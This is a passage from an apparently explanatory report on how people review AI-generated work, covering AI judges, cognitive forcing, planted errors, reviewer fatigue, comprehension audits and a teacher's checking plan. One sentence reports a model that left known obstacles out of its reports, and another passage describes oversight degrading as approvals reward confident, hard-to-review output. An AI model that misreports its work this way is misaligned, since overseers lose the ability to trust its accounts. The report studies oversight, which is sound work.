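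An AI judge can also agree with most experts while missing a legitimate minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Nutanong, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI models marked answers from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and none of the models reproduced that reading.

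Agreement with experts is also a poor measure of a reviewing model when the experts miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a company's test in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The company had an interest in that result, but a model that found real errors the experts missed would score lower on agreement for doing so. The best use of a second model is probably to list specific objections that a person can check. Under the EU's rules, the model's review does not count as human review.

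### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by having them record their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 on people making decisions with AI advice. It reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues' account of the study in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

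Ghosh and colleagues then tried cognitive forcing with generative AI. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. They put an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then gave feedback on the work.

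The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and the group that imagined changes accepted the most, although participants found imagining changes more helpful. The only statistically significant difference in overreliance was between these two groups, so this comparison did not show that either exercise was better than none.

The assumptions group had given the most accurate feedback, but when a further analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks, its odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no exercise. The result for tasks with errors also reversed, from less accurate feedback to more accurate. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had actually predicted inaccurate feedback, but that is only a guess. As published, the experiment is weak support for adding such questions to a writing tool.

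Huang and colleagues' study gives more encouraging evidence for judging a claim before looking at the AI's case for it. PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. The researchers had planted 143 claims with known answers, and the specialists knew that some claims were tests but not which ones. They judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Rejecting every planted claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false, so the specialists' main problem was accepting false claims.

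The experts then saw an AI agent's verdict on each disputed claim, with its evidence, and decided whether it was better than their own. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, above the agent's 73%. They accepted most of its valid corrections, and it misled them on only 2.8% of the claims. After two more rounds with stronger agents, they reached 90.9%. The study doesn't isolate the benefit of judging before seeing the AI's verdict, because no group saw the verdict first and part of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again.

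Building the full set of 944 claims also took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim. Of the versions of their own checking agent that the researchers priced, the best was right 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim and lowered accuracy to 76.3%. At those rates, checking a guide with 200 statements would cost about $232 or $42. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the agent had helped to revise the answers that the researchers used to score it.

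Committing to a judgement first may make people stubborn as well as independent. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and could revise their own. They recognised 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

### Planted errors, rotation and breaks

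Planted errors are meant to keep a reviewer attentive when real errors are rare. A colleague inserts known mistakes into a copy of the document, keeps a list of them, and later tells the reviewer which ones they missed. Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how companies use generative AI, and in *Humans in the Loop* they recommend planted errors along with rewards for vigilance. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

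None of them reports a test. The closest evidence is from the programmers who supervised a coding agent. They fixed more silent defects after learning how they were doing, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Research on rare targets suggests that planting errors could help, because it makes errors less rare. It also suggests planting them fairly often, because when targets stayed rare, feedback seemed to make people even more reluctant to report one.

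Planted errors can also show roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose a colleague plants ten errors in a rent report, and the charity's researcher finds six of them along with three real ones. The researcher seems to catch about 60% of errors, so the report probably had about five real errors (3/0.6), two of which remain. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and probably too low, because planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. The colleague must then remove all ten planted errors, including the four the researcher missed, before the report goes out.

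Coney also recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and bringing in outside experts. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and shifts. These ideas fit what researchers know about attention, but their effect on the review of AI-generated documents is unproven. Rotation can also make reviews worse, because knowledge of the subject helps people find errors. A history teacher, for example, is a poor replacement for a biology teacher. Limiting the time for each document, rather than the time between breaks, would probably do harm, as it seems to have done with patent examiners.

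### Designing the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that anyone who builds or uses AI agents should prioritise such measures. They think overseeing agents gradually weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge it requires. They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities, and employers to provide training, reasonable workloads and regular practice without AI. They also want reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work.

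They warn that poor review could make the systems themselves worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user who approves anything fluent will reward confident, easily skimmed output, which could make later versions harder to review. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk, not a measured effect.

Employers could look for warning signs, such as reviewers spending less and less time on each document while approving just as many, or no longer asking for more information. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers could also inflate their recorded time by leaving a document open.

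They answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for permission, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply is more convincing for an agent that deletes files than for one that writes a study guide, because a guide, like search results, is something for the user to evaluate.

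Mitchell and colleagues agree with the second objection that better tools and explanations are necessary, but not that they will be enough. They point out that people need attention to use an explanation and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. No interface can help a reviewer whose employer allows too little time.

The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes progress nobody has demonstrated, and that users' approval is a poor guide for training because people like agreeable, confident output. For factual errors in documents, the objection is stronger than they allow, because switching to a more accurate model can remove more errors than a partial check. But accuracy and candour don't always improve together. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

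Their list of remedies is useful, but they do not test it. They recommend using several remedies together, and each takes time. A remedy is worth that time only if it catches more errors than ordinary checking would in the same time, and few studies have made that comparison.

### Testing whether people understand what they approve

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes "comprehension audits", which would test the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work itself. The proposal is for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. In the paper's large sample of open-source AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by at least half since early 2024.

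An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it before telling the team. The team then attends a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes and is much like an oral exam. Team members can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. At least one member must be able to explain each important aspect of the work, including why the team made its main choices. They don't have to explain things that no one in the field understands, such as why a model behaves as it does.

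The team can pass the audit, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Auditors would test only a sample. If teams would fail 10% of audits, 22 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance.

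Audits could turn employees into scapegoats for systems they don't control. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues would hold the team responsible as a group, bar the company from punishing individuals, and apply the consequences to the release. They prefer mandatory audits by someone the company did not choose, because auditors might go easy on a company that pays them. They also say nobody has yet shown that leaving the checking to AI is safe enough.

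Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company, and the proposal describes its own grading rules as immature. For documents, an audit would also solve only part of the problem, because a biology teacher could explain cellular respiration perfectly without having read page seven of the guide. But it could expose an employee who approved 50 reports a day and couldn't explain any of them. Expecting an audit might also make people read more carefully, as accountability has in some experiments. For ordinary documents, it might be enough for a manager to pick one report a week and ask the person who approved it to explain the main finding and its source.

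### Twenty minutes for the study guide

To prepare for the review, the biology teacher can attach the textbook chapter and the list of test topics to the request and ask for a page number beside each important claim. Once the guide is ready, the teacher gives it and the chapter to another company's model and asks for the five most serious disagreements between the guide and the chapter, with page numbers. The teacher can start on the plan while this model works.

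| Minutes | What the teacher does | What this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Lists the topics on the test before opening the guide, then looks for each one | Missing topics, such as fermentation |
| 3–11 | Answers the 12 practice questions with the textbook open, then looks at the answer key | Errors in the key, including glycolysis |
| 11–17 | Looks up 12 risky statements, starting with the second model's five objections | Wrong locations, quantities or stages |
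| 17–20 | Looks up six statements chosen at random | Errors where the teacher expected none |

A teacher who reads the answer key first may accept its claim that glycolysis takes place in the mitochondria. Finding the answer in the textbook first gives the teacher a reason to question the key. A teacher who catches the error then has to correct page seven as well.

The plan allows half a minute for most lookups, which is realistic only if the answer is easy to find in the textbook. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used several tools to check an article full of data and averaged six verdicts each in 24 minutes. At four minutes per verdict, the last nine minutes of the plan would cover two statements instead of 18.

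Even at full speed, the teacher checks only 30 of the guide's 200 statements. Suppose the guide contains two errors on average, the teacher chooses statements well enough that half of the errors fall among those 30, and the teacher catches 70% of the errors they check. The review then removes 0.7 errors on average and leaves 1.3. Checking 30 random statements would remove only 0.21, so choosing well more than triples the benefit, but the guide would probably still contain an error.

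With this plan, the teacher would also miss any error the textbook shares and any omission that isn't on their list. They could also miss a clear but misleading analogy, because the textbook has no matching sentence to compare it with. The teacher can at least tell the class on Monday which parts of the guide they checked, and ask students to trust the textbook over the guide and speak up if they find a disagreement.
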